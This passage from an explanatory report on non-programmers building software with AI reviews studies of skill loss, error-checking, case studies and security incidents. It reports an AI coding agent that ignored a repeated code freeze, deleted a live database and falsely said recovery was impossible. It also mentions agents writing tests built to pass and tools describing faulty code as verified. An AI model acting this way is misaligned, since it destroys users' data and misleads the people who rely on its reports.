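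Fan distinguishes the help an AI offers from the thinking a person does. Experimenters can decide who gets hints, but not how hard anyone thinks about them. A bored student may click through hints until the solution is obvious, while a curious one may study a complete answer line by line. In trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), which Fan summarizes, a total of 1,222 people worked on tasks with or without AI. Those with AI later did worse without it, and most of the loss was among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Because participants chose what to ask for, those who asked for solutions may also have differed from the others in how much they wanted to learn.

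In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's habits by deducting points for help. They asked 124 adults, with an average age of 40, to put six objects in order from a set of clues. Everyone solved puzzles without help at the beginning and the end. In between, some could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI show where one object belonged. People who lost few points for this help improved a little less than people who had no AI, though the evidence for that difference is weak. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. Those who worked on each puzzle for longer before asking improved more, but they too chose when to ask, so the extra work may not have caused the improvement.

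People who do more of the thinking themselves seem to learn more. Fan treats this thinking as a strong candidate for the cause, but not an established one, because no trial has randomly assigned how much of it people do.

### Records of 10,419 competitive programmers

Most of these experiments were short, and Shen and Tamkin note that skills normally take months or years to form. Yao examined a much longer period, using records from 2018 to 2025 of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers practice on set problems and compete for ratings like those in chess. The records do not show who used AI. Yao inferred it from three changes in how people practiced:

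- They solved more problems at the first attempt.
- They needed fewer attempts for each problem they solved.
- After a failed attempt, they less often tried again within half an hour.

Someone who submits an AI's solution would tend to do all three. The solution often works the first time, and when it fails, the user can't quickly fix code they didn't write.

After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users whose practice fitted this pattern more closely improved less. Their rating gain was about 18 points smaller when the pattern was one standard deviation stronger, or 6% of the average 300-point gain. Yao found no clear relationship among users who had reached the final of either of two elite contests that supervise contestants and keep AI out. Among the 67 recent entrants who had reached one of those finals, a larger shift toward the pattern went with better team results. Yao's explanation is that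 people who let AI replace practice are unlikely to qualify, so the finalists are mostly people who use it alongside practice.

The pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use, however. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, although Yao found that higher-rated users did not fit the pattern more closely before AI was available. People's habits also did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. The difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, where the AI of the time was weak, and close to zero on the easiest ones. Yao concedes that a gradual change in how people practice could explain the shift as well as AI does. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because nobody supervises Codeforces contests.

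The 18 points are therefore weak evidence of a small effect in people who are trying to become excellent programmers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar loss among mathematics students. It uses millions of records from a commercial learning platform and compares problems that an AI could easily answer with problems it could not. This comparison makes it less likely that a general change in study habits explains the loss, but the records still come from people who were using the platform to learn.

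### When the missing learning matters

Hardly any of the participants in these experiments resemble Radochia. They were working programmers, computer science students, or children in a programming course. The adults in Wu and colleagues' trial solved puzzles and had no project to build.

The comparison in most of the trials doesn't fit Radochia either, because the people without AI did the same exercise by hand and learned from it. Without an agent, he would have had no watch app and would have learned nothing about programming. Using the agent at least taught him that an app needs a reliable source of data. None of these experiments compares people who build with AI to people who build nothing, so they can't show that he learned less than he otherwise would have.

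These experiments apply better to the translator, who could study Python instead of using an agent. If she has the agent write everything and never asks how it works, she should not expect to be able to program afterward, however many tools she makes. Since she only wants her invoices done, this is a loss only if she will need the skill later.

The translator will find it harder to know what she will need. Shen and Tamkin worry about engineers who must supervise AI-written code at work, and the programmers who used AI in their experiment were furthest behind at finding errors. The translator may never need that skill if an agent can find and fix any errors in her tool, but if it can't, she will discover too late that she needed it. How likely she is to need it depends on whether knowing code helps people get better results from an AI, which other researchers have tested directly.

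Schools have more reason to worry, because pupils write programs in order to learn. Among the students in Sydney, the group that handed in better programs remembered less, so marks based on those programs would have favored the wrong group as a measure of learning. To find out what pupils have learned, schools need to test them without AI at least some of the time.

Someone who builds a tool for herself and wants to learn along the way doesn't need to give up the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had the AI write code and then asked about it took 24 minutes, only four and a half minutes more than those who had it write everything. Their scores were high, but a group of two is too small to prove much. Still, she can ask the same kinds of questions about her own program, and a few days later try to make a small change to it without help.

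## Studies of who can direct an AI and catch its mistakes

Knowing how to program may help the translator even though she will never look at the code of her invoice tool. People who can program may describe what they want more exactly, as Ng believes, or know where programs tend to go wrong and look there. Researchers have tried to find out how much this knowledge helps by watching people direct an AI and by asking them to find its mistakes.

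### Making a program and checking it

AI has made programs much easier to make, but checking them is a different task. Checking is easiest when the result is on the screen. Thorgeirsson and colleagues point out that people can often judge an interface quickly even if it would take them a long time to build. For example, someone who asks for a calendar grid and gets one long column of dates will notice at once.

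A wrong sum, by contrast, looks just like a right one. One example comes from DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), in which researchers at Columbia University describe faults in more than 15 applications they built with AI tools. An online shop is supposed to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent takes 10% off each item that costs over $40. Suppose the owner tries three orders:

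| Order | Correct price | Price with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One item at $50 | $45 | $45 |
| Items at $50 and $10 | $54 | $55 |
| Items at $25 and $20 | $40.50 | $45 |

If she tries only the single-item order, the shop seems to work. She could catch the mistake with either of the other orders, but only if she works out the correct price herself.

Rules about who can see which data are even harder to check. Suppose the swimming club's volunteer asks for an app in which members can see only their own addresses. She logs in as the administrator and sees everyone's, as she should. To test the rule, she has to log in as an ordinary member and try to open another member's page, but nothing on her screen would lead her to do that.

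A program can also appear to work when it has failed. DAPLab describes a journal app whose AI summary button did not work. The app instead displayed a ready-made sentence about having had a good day.

Even a visible result can mislead people. Zeng, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding*, studied 78 computer science students who spent a week building interactive charts with AI. One student's map used darker colors for places in New York with more crime. When the student narrowed the period from 2006–2024 to 2013–2014, the highest count fell from about 302,000 to about 34,000, but the map looked much the same because the agent had made the color scale adjust to each period. To notice the problem, the student had to think about what the colors meant.

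### A hundred students who could not see the code

Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested how well people direct an AI when they can judge a program only by using it. They recruited 100 students in Zurich, each for a paid session of 105 minutes. The students built small web applications by typing requests to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. They could try out each version and return to an earlier one, but they could not see the code.

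Each student had three tasks. In one they copied an application, and in another they added features to one. The third used a toy application with labels that gave no clue to its purpose, so the AI could not fill in the gaps from its knowledge of similar programs. The researchers gave students a working sample to explore instead of a written description, which students could have pasted into the chat. Students had to put what the sample did into their own words. A grader who did not know the students' test results scored each feature. On average, students earned 45% of the available marks, and the best earned 83%.

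The students also took a computer science test that did not depend on any particular programming language, took a test of general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. The researchers then calculated how closely the results went together:

| | Correlation with application score | After controlling for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
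| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 means that in about 63% of pairs of these students, the one who did better on the computer science test would also build the better applications. The figure for the essay is about 59%, so both relationships are real but have many exceptions, since the figure would be 50% with no relationship.

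The right-hand column compares students who reason equally well, because good reasoners tend to do better on all the tests. The link with computer science weakens but remains. The link with writing is no longer statistically significant. If there were no link, chance would produce a figure at least that far from zero about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. This leaves open whether writing skill helps by itself. Students who wrote better essays did tend to write better prompts, and prompt quality correlated more strongly with the application score (0.48) than any of the tests did.

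Nobody could see the code, so if knowing more computer science helped students, it must have helped with something other than reading code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that these students may have been better at breaking a problem into parts, or may have known more exact words for what they wanted. Practice with AI does not seem to explain the difference, since students who used AI more often in daily life built somewhat worse applications.

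Every participant had taken an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming before, so the study compares people who know some computer science with people who know more, and includes no true beginners like Radochia. It also can't show that teaching someone to code would raise their score, because students who do well in computer science may already have been patient and precise enough to direct an AI well without any courses. To test that, researchers would have to teach programming to a randomly chosen half of a group of beginners and then have everyone build something with the code hidden.

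The sample applications also made checking unusually easy, because a student who wondered whether a button worked correctly could press the same button in the sample and compare. The translator has no finished invoice tool to compare hers with.

### Marketing staff and a flawed analysis

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave people no such sample. They asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to find the flaws in an AI's analysis of sales data from a fictional television company. None had worked in programming or data science. The participants read a plain English explanation of the analysis, and Virk and Liu had corrected the explanation wherever it didn't match the code. Each of the eight tasks carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes. Everyone earned $8, and the three who did best earned another $6.

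One task asked how much sales would rise above their average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI should have predicted sales at many prices in that range and picked the best result. It tried only $1,000, without checking whether another price, such as $900 or $1,150, would have been better. Only five of the ten people noticed this, although noticing it takes no knowledge of code or statistics.

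Virk and Liu then had the AI produce new analyses with the same flaw and showed them to 18 other people. This time the explanation set out each step of the method separately. For the pricing task, nine people saw only these steps, and eight of them noticed the flaw. The other nine also saw two alternative methods for each step, and only four of them noticed it. The alternatives may have distracted them, since many were technical and the flaw was simple. The difference could also be due to chance, because the groups were so small. On four of the other tasks, people found more flaws when they saw alternatives.

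The original ten also missed problems they should have recognized from their jobs. Most did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. In general, they were better at noticing a wrong step than a missing one.

These results don't show that the staff needed to learn programming, because Virk and Liu had no programmers to compare them with and several of the flaws had nothing to do with code. Virk and Liu think the staff found it hard to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting, and some seemed not to care much about the method. A programming course might make such settings more familiar, but so might an hour spent practicing on other people's analyses, asking what the analyst tried and what they left out.

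### Where builders get stuck

Participants in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* judged finished work, but Weber (2025), in *Feasibility of AI-Assisted Programming for End-User Development*, had industrial engineering students in Germany build an online survey. They used ChatGPT or a similar assistant, and the survey had to save its answers in a Google spreadsheet. Of the 33 who reported back, 24 said their survey worked, and most of those had spent at least two or three hours on it.

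Most of the participants, whom Weber calls non-programmers, had some basic coding skills from introductory classes, and only about a quarter said they had none. The 24 successes were also self-reported. Master's students reported success more often than bachelor's students (18 of 21, against 6 of 12), but the task counted toward the master's students' grades and Weber had told them to work in pairs, so their additional education may explain little of the difference.

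The most common difficulty, which 15 students mentioned, was connecting the survey to the spreadsheet. This is also the hardest part to see, because a survey can look finished and show a thank-you message without saving any answers. Anyone can test this by filling in the survey and then opening the spreadsheet, but it helps to know that the page is separate from the place where it stores its data.

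In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (2025), Chou, Jiang and colleagues watched about 16 hours of YouTube videos of seven people building software with AI. One of them, who was not a professional programmer, worked on a web application for nearly five hours without opening a code file. Over about an hour, this user sent 31 prompts in a row that contained only error messages. Karpathy worked this way too, but he could read the code if that failed. The user in the study envied senior developers for recognizing "kwargs", a Python term for inputs passed to a function by name.

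The same user had trouble with a race condition, a bug where two parts of a program use the same data at once and the result depends on which one finishes first. Programmers often fix this with a lock, which makes one part wait for the other. The user instead suggested adding delays, which make a clash less likely but don't prevent it. A programmer could have asked for a lock without looking at the code.

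But general programming experience is not always enough. Chou and colleagues counted the prompts that repeated an earlier request without adding anything new. Nearly 40% of this amateur's prompts did so. The share was about as high for a professional programmer making a 3D game, who admitted not knowing enough about game engines to direct the AI. Another amateur, whose background suited the project, repeated far fewer requests. Knowing about the kind of program being built may have mattered more than being a professional, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from seven people performing for an audience.

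Experienced developers can also use their knowledge without reading every line of code. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 of them working with coding agents. Three were doing unfamiliar work and did not always review the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions. Two of them stopped it from installing additional software.

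### Mistakes that better models remove

The AI in all of these studies is now old. Virk and Liu used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and even the agents that Huang and colleagues observed date from 2025. This is hard to avoid because studies of people take so long. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compares programming tools in a study that began in August 2025. By the following summer, the researchers expected a newer coding agent to narrow the differences they had measured.

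In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had newer agents build the same application 90 times, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The application was an online board where a team posts and discusses notes. Mehta checked each version for 14 features and requirements. When one failed, Mehta told the agent what had gone wrong but not why, much as the user with the 31 error messages had done. Of 100 such failures, the agent fixed 89 after one message. Seven of the other 11 came from two attempts with a much weaker model, Qwen.

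More reasoning also prevented many of the failures. Opus 4.7 built a faultless application at the first attempt in 5 of 18 runs on its "high" reasoning setting and in 16 of 18 on the next setting up. But when Mehta added a paragraph asking for an attractive design, only one of six runs on the higher setting was faultless.

Someone who has never heard of "kwargs" would therefore probably get much further today. But Mehta gave the agents a detailed specification and knew exactly what to check, while most people who make an app for themselves have neither a specification nor a checklist. People also keep changing their minds. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested three AI systems, including Opus 4.7, by having them build four applications and then add to and change them in stages. The researchers compared each version with expectations they had written in advance and found 23 faults, with at least one in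 every application and from every system.

In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to make an app with a Romanian interface. It was nearly free of bugs after four rounds of testing and repair, although Google's tool had described the code as verified in every round. The researchers conclude that non-developers could do the same. That may be true, but the researchers tested the app themselves, using a formal procedure they had designed.

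Better models can make up for a user's weakness at checking. The chance that a mistake gets through is

**chance that the AI makes the mistake × chance that the user misses it**

In the invented figures for the translator, her tool had a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake that she would not notice. That would be the risk if the AI got the tax calculation wrong one time in ten and she missed half of those mistakes. If a better model got it wrong only one time in 25, her risk would fall to 2%, the same as if she had learned to code and kept the old model. This assumes that she stays equally alert, but she might well check less carefully once the AI was nearly always right.

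Virk and Liu's results are therefore less outdated than the model they used. A current model would probably try more than one price, so people would encounter this flaw less often. But a better model would not by itself make them more likely to notice the flaw when it did occur.

### Mistakes that may remain

A better model helps less when the person asks for the wrong thing. Suppose the translator tells the agent to add 20% tax to every invoice because she doesn't know that a different rule applies to some of her foreign clients. The agent can follow her instructions and still produce wrong invoices. A programmer who knew nothing about tax would miss this too, even after reading every line of code, but an accountant who had never seen any code might notice it on the first foreign invoice.

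A strong agent may know the tax rule itself and could ask where her clients live, but current agents don't ask very often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who have different needs and often leave some of them unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Another AI played the users, and the agents were not writing software. An agent may also guess correctly without asking. Still, people can't yet rely on an AI to ask about what they forgot to mention.

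Training doesn't eliminate the difficulty of expressing oneself either. The students in Zeng and colleagues' study had studied computer science, and many used current coding agents, but the difficulty they listed most often was getting the AI to understand what they meant (43.6%).

The other lasting problem is that people can't always tell whether the result is right. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students who had built applications with coding agents. 61% thought they could write instructions that led to the result they wanted, but only 36% thought they could judge whether the code was correct. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 people, suggests that non-developers are about as aware as professionals that AI-written code can be faulty, but are less able to do something about it.

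Professional developers also miss mistakes in AI-written code. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. One such bug in a whole career was enough to count, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens. Developers who read the code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. How well they understood the code depended on whether they had written it themselves or their team shared conventions for it, not on seniority. Knowing how to code thus helps with checking mainly when people take the time to read the code, and people who are vibe coding choose not to.

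People can ask the agent to test the program, which works well for slips but less well for misunderstandings. If the agent misinterprets the shop's discount as applying to single items, it may write a test that expects $45 for the two items at $25 and $20, and the faulty program will pass. One of the professionals in Chou and colleagues' videos suspected that the AI had written its tests to pass. This person looked at the values inside the running program, thought of more unusual cases with the AI's help, and found a bug.

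The translator could test the tool herself by comparing its totals with her own records for 20 old invoices, including a refund, an invoice to a foreign client and one from the last day of the tax year. That would catch most mistakes in the calculation. Neither this check nor learning Python would catch a tax rule that she has been getting wrong for years.

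## What people without training build, and how they check it

People don't always check their programs as carefully as the translator could check hers. The evidence on what they do comes from a survey and from accounts of individual projects, several written by the builders themselves.

### A survey of 162 people who vibe code

For *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe questioned 162 people in February 2026, all of whom said they vibe coded. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and fell into three groups of 54. The non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. The novices had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and the professionals wrote or reviewed code for a job or for research.

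The non-developers mostly built things for their own use or enjoyment. Of the 54, 64.8% vibe coded as a hobby or creative outlet, 55.6% for personal projects and 27.8% for work (they could choose more than one reason). Among the professionals, 68.5% did it for work. About half of the non-developers had made small scripts or automations, and just under a third had made web or phone apps. More than three-quarters used ChatGPT, and only one used Cursor, a code editor built around AI.

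Almost half of the non-developers (46.3%) never coded without AI. The rest did at least some coding without it, so the group probably includes people who had taught themselves a little. People also didn't always classify themselves consistently. The researchers could compare 96 people's answers with those they had given four weeks earlier, and 25 had put themselves in a different group.

People rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the median ratings for some of them, in shortened form:

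| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding lets me build software I could not have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Vibe-coded software is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
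| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups judged the quality of AI-written code similarly, with no statistically significant difference on any of six statements about it. They differed more in what they did when something went wrong. When asked separately how often they checked AI-written code before using it, about 45% of professionals said "always", and the only people who said "never" were non-developers.

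The researchers call this mismatch between knowing about faults and being able to deal with them a "perception-action gap". They offer it as a hypothesis because they asked people what they do and did not watch them do it. Professionals may also feel more pressure to say they always check.

The statements about quality were also very general. Someone who has read a few news stories can agree that vibe-coded software is "often fragile" without knowing that a membership app might show one member's address to another. Mehta's tests of newer agents suggest that prompting again after an error may now be a sensible habit.

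It is also unclear what "checking the code" means to somebody who can't read it. Radochia might have answered "never", even though he spent hours testing his watch app. The three groups responded similarly to the statement about careful testing or review, which clearly includes trying the program out. The groups may therefore differ more in whether they read the code than in how much they test.

The researchers then adjusted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how many hours they spent coding without it. After that, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Each step up in hours of coding without AI went with about 15% higher odds of checking more often. That fits the idea that practice makes people better at checking, but people who like to know how things work may do more of both. Hours of coding without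 AI are also a large part of what makes someone a professional, so it is not surprising that group membership added little once those hours were counted.

The researchers deliberately chose equal groups, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of all vibe coders are non-developers. Prolific's members are also used to working online and answering questionnaires, so the percentages may not hold for people such as retirees who have just started using ChatGPT.

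### Camera tools by and for blind people

We have to rely on accounts of individual projects to find out whether the programs worked. One good account can prove that something is possible, but such accounts are a poor guide to how often it happens, because people who give up on an app seldom write about it and news sites choose the most dramatic accidents.

*Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) describes how five blind or low-vision people made 37 camera tools in two months using ProgramAT, a phone app the researchers had built for the study. A user described a tool in words and GitHub's Copilot wrote it. The user then pointed the phone's camera at something and got an answer as speech, tones or vibration. If the answer was no good, the user described the problem and Copilot changed the tool.

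Some of the tools did things that no product on the market did. One of the five made a tool that described people's hand gestures. He could have asked a sighted person, or called Aira, which connects blind people with sighted helpers by video, but said, "realistically, I'm not gonna do that". Another made a tool to read his kitchen scale and one to help him find his Uber. He valued the Uber tool far more, because a talking scale costs $20 or $30 and nobody sells a car identifier. These tools are a stronger case for customization than Litt and colleagues' index cards.

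Checking was harder than usual because the makers couldn't see whether a tool had described a scene correctly. They often began with things they already knew. One woman who wanted to sort her mail in bulk first tried her tool on a few letters she could already identify. She also worried about where the photographs went, since they showed her home address. The man with the kitchen scale made a tool to tell him which way a door opened. It could detect whether the hinges were visible but couldn't determine the direction. When a tool failed like this, he would try the same job in a general chatbot. If that failed too, he blamed the underlying AI model and stopped trying to fix his tool.

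Changes also caused trouble. One maker liked his car finder but found it slow, so he asked for more speed. Copilot replaced the AI model that recognized cars with a faster, less capable one, and the tool began announcing cars quickly but often wrongly. Another maker wanted to know where the food was on his plate, described as positions on a clock. But ProgramAT's own instructions to Copilot allowed only the upper half of the clock, a rule he had no reason to expect. The instructions were written on the assumption that the user was walking and that anything at six o'clock was behind him.

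The first five tools made by the man with the kitchen scale, all in the first month, failed. He had been dictating his requests, and found that the agent treated his passing remarks like "a Bible verse". Before making the car identifier, he wrote down exactly what he wanted, and it became his most successful tool.

The five were two doctoral students in computing and information science, a software engineer, an accessibility engineer and an instructor in assistive technology, so none was a typical beginner. Seehorn and colleagues chose technically skilled people partly because ProgramAT required some knowledge of Git, a system programmers use to track versions. They also wanted failures to reflect the AI's limits rather than its users' inexperience. All five co-authored the study and talked to the other researchers every week.

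Their skills made a difference. The woman with the mail sorter is a software engineer, and when it worked badly she looked into the code and found that her explanation of which letters were worth opening had never reached the AI model that examined the photographs. Someone without her training could have asked Copilot to list what the sorter was sending to the model, but would first have had to suspect that something was missing. The study is good evidence that custom tools are valuable, but much weaker evidence that people can make them without technical knowledge.

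### A school-trips application in Romanian

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a builder with much less training. Cristina Mancas teaches children aged 6 to 11 in Bucharest and has no background in software development. When she needed an app, her co-author Christian Mancas, a database researcher, would build it for her. Several times over the years she had wanted him to teach her the basics, but she never found the time.

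This time she wrote a long description, in Romanian, of an app to manage school trips. It included rules a teacher would know, such as that a class has between 10 and 27 pupils, a child must be at least six to enroll, and only pupils in a class can join its trips. The app also had to list pupils who had not paid by the day before a trip. Google AI Studio, a website for building apps with Google's models, produced the app in about seven minutes, in good Romanian and with demonstration data. The tool reported that it had followed all the requirements and rules.

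The two then spent more than 24 hours testing it. She tried out how it behaved while he examined the database behind it, and they found plenty wrong:

- The calendar for choosing a birth date rejected dates before 2013, but users could type in any date they liked, including one in the future.
- When a birth date changed, the age beside it stayed the same.
- The app let them move a monastery visit to the year 1.
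- Two tables of totals had an extra column of internal numbers, which pushed the headings out of line with the figures.
- The on-screen list of pupils who owed money included everyone who had signed up for a trip.

A teacher could notice all of these without reading any code, if she had the patience to enter wrong information on purpose. By contrast, Christian Mancas thought the hidden database was almost perfectly designed, but he had added four technical instructions to her description to reduce the risk of serious bugs. One was to enforce "referential integrity", which prevents a trip from belonging to a class that doesn't exist. She probably wouldn't have known to ask for that, so we can't tell from this case how good the database would have been without his instructions.

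Mancas and Mancas left the repairs for a later paper and planned to give Google AI Studio the whole list of faults at once. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* appears to be that later paper. If so, people still had to find the remaining faults in each round before the AI could fix them.

Christian Mancas built his own version by hand in Microsoft Access, a database program, in about four hours. That is a sixth of the 24 hours the pair spent on testing, although his version would have needed testing too. Cristina Mancas would not have come close to building a database with nine linked tables, even if she had spent those 24 hours on programming lessons.

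One teacher's experience cannot prove the paper's conclusion that "almost anybody" can vibe code successfully. She already used Access applications skillfully, had just completed an online Google course in AI for which she made more than 20 other projects, and had an expert to call on. Still, she got an app that she could not have written, in a language other than English, and she understood its purpose well enough to find many of its faults.

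The pupils on the page were invented. Before entering real names and birth dates, a school would need to find out who else could open it.

### Doctors' tools, and how much checking each one needs

Doctors face the same problem with patients' records. Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Vibe coding for clinicians*, are clinicians with differing amounts of programming experience, many of them at eye hospitals. Their simplest example is a calculator for patients who have regular eye injections. The doctor adjusts the gap between injections, usually between 4 and 16 weeks, and has to know how long it has been since the last one. Because patients miss appointments and clinics run late, somebody ends up counting weeks on a calendar.

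The calculator takes two dates and shows the time between them in weeks and days. It took less than 15 minutes to make with a browser-based tool. The clinicians estimate that it saves about 30 seconds per patient, so after 30 patients it had saved as much time as it took to make. Few programs do this well under Blackwell's attention investment model, which weighs the effort of writing a program against the effort it saves.

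Even a program this small can go wrong. From March 1 to April 5, 2026, is exactly five weeks, but British clocks went forward an hour in between. A program that counted complete 24-hour periods would find only 34 and report four weeks and six days. A doctor who can't read code could catch this by trying dates on both sides of a clock change, if she thought of it. Ong and colleagues report that they reviewed both the code and the results before anyone used the calculator.

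They propose three levels of checking, depending on who uses a tool and what it affects:

- For a personal tool with no patient data and no bearing on clinical decisions, the maker's own testing is enough.
- For a tool that a team or department uses, such as one for scheduling, a second person should review the logic and a named person should look after it.
- For a tool that patients use, that holds identifiable data or that could directly influence clinical decisions, the institution should review it formally before any real use. A professional developer should preferably be involved.

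This is a more practical version of Willison's rule about software for other people, though applying it takes some judgment. Ong and colleagues put the injection calculator in the lowest category because one doctor uses it and it only does arithmetic. But the doctor uses the answer to decide when to treat the patient next, which seems to be a clinical decision.

A tool can also move into a category that requires more checks. After eye surgery, patients may have to take several kinds of drops at changing intervals. Studies that recorded doses electronically found that patients took only about half of their doses. The winners of a competition at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London used Lovable to make the Cataract Calendar, which prints a schedule of drops for each patient. Ong and colleagues rate it as a departmental tool for now, but they plan an institutional review and further checks before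 a trial because patients will soon rely on it.

The clinicians call a grounding in the basics of coding "perhaps the most essential requirement" for getting the benefits of AI. They want beginners to save earlier versions, record their prompts and understand enough about programs to notice when the AI has chosen a poor structure. They base this advice on experience and didn't test whether doctors who follow it make better tools. Their own scheme requires less, since a doctor who can't code can still test a personal calculator herself and bring in a developer for anything patients will use.

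### The attack on EnrichLead

In March 2025, a man known online as Leo Jr. was selling subscriptions to EnrichLead, a service that finds possible customers for businesses. He couldn't program, and had boasted to his followers that AI had built the service. According to Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem*, some developers took his posts as a challenge, looked for weaknesses, and soon found several.

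One problem was that his API keys were in code that users could reach. An API key is a secret string that a program uses to prove it has permission to use a service, so anyone who copies the key can use the service in its owner's name. The other problem was that the paywall sent the paid material to every visitor and relied on the page's styling to hide it from those who had not paid. A visitor could turn the hiding off with the browser's built-in tools for inspecting a page.

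Leo Jr. could have avoided both mistakes if he had known that visitors can read and change anything a website sends to their browser. So secret keys have to stay on the server, the computer that sends out the pages, and the server has to decide who has paid. He could have learned this in a few minutes without studying a programming language, and then told the AI to build the service that way. Testing the service as a paying customer would not have revealed either mistake, because it worked correctly for paying customers.

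However, it can be hard for a beginner to know which advice to trust. Indie Hackers offered its readers a prompt for a better paywall, which would scramble the material and record in the visitor's browser whether they had subscribed. A visitor could change that record too. The article called its suggestions "very flimsy" and said that a secure paywall needs a server, but that this might be too complicated for non-programmers. A reader objected in the comments that nobody should recommend such a paywall at all, and someone who has never heard of a server can't easily tell which of them is right.

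Indie Hackers also points out that attackers target popular products built by experienced programmers. Unlike those programmers, Leo Jr. didn't understand what the attackers were doing to his service. He shut it down within hours of the article's publication.

No single company could have prevented his mistakes by fixing its own product. By that summer, Replit had some built-in security scans, which its customer SaaStr considered helpful but insufficient. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* that by December even the head of a leading AI coding company was warning people about vibe coding. AI-built apps were still exposing medical and financial records in May 2026, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026).

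### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Outsiders attacked EnrichLead, but Jason Lemkin lost his data to his own coding agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run business software companies. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app for SaaStr with Replit's agent. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

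Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and by SaaStr's account had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. When some of its database searches returned nothing, it ran commands that deleted the live data. It then told him that he could not get the data back, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

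The deletion was possible because the app had only one database. Programmers normally keep at least two, one with the real data and one for experiments, so that a mistake while building the app can't harm customers. Lemkin's team had assumed Replit worked this way. "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database," SaaStr wrote afterwards.

Lemkin could have found this out by asking. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a newcomer to this kind of work asks how to protect live data while improving an app, and learns from a reply that Replit does not directly allow separate databases. By January 2025, other users had worked around this by opening a second database with another company and giving the agent its address. Lemkin could have done the same without writing code, but he would have needed to know that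 live and experimental data should be kept separate, and to ask whether they were.

He also needed to know that telling an agent what to do doesn't prevent it from doing something else. An agent may fail to follow even eleven warnings in capitals, but denying it permission to change a database protects the database whatever the agent does.

The false claim about recovery was easier to check. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, already stated that a rollback (a return to an earlier version) "affects your entire development environment". Lemkin told Fortune he had since learned that all AIs "lie", and said he would challenge such a claim next time instead of relying on it.

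Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Within days, the company began giving each app separate databases. It also improved its rollbacks, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that users still could not enforce a real code freeze.

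Lemkin's company kept using the method. SaaStr's *We’ve Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production* describes putting three apps built with AI assistance into real use within 30 days. It says people without technical training can now build things they never could before, but that the promise of simply describing an app and releasing it is dangerously misleading.

According to Replit, by December 2026 every app had one database for building and another for live data, and the agent could read the live one but not modify it. Beginners now get this protection without having to know they need it. Replit could fix the problem for all its customers at once because the fault was in its own system.

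Some risk remains when makers publish a new version, because changes to the structure of the experimental database then carry over to the live one. Suppose the swimming club's volunteer has the agent rename the column "phone" to "mobile". When she publishes the change, Replit prompts her to confirm that she renamed the column. If she doesn't confirm it, the members' phone numbers disappear from the live app. Replit warns her about changes that could remove data and requires her approval before making them. She can also try the new version on a temporary copy first and check whether a few members' numbers are still there.

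## Errors and security holes in programs that non-programmers have put to use

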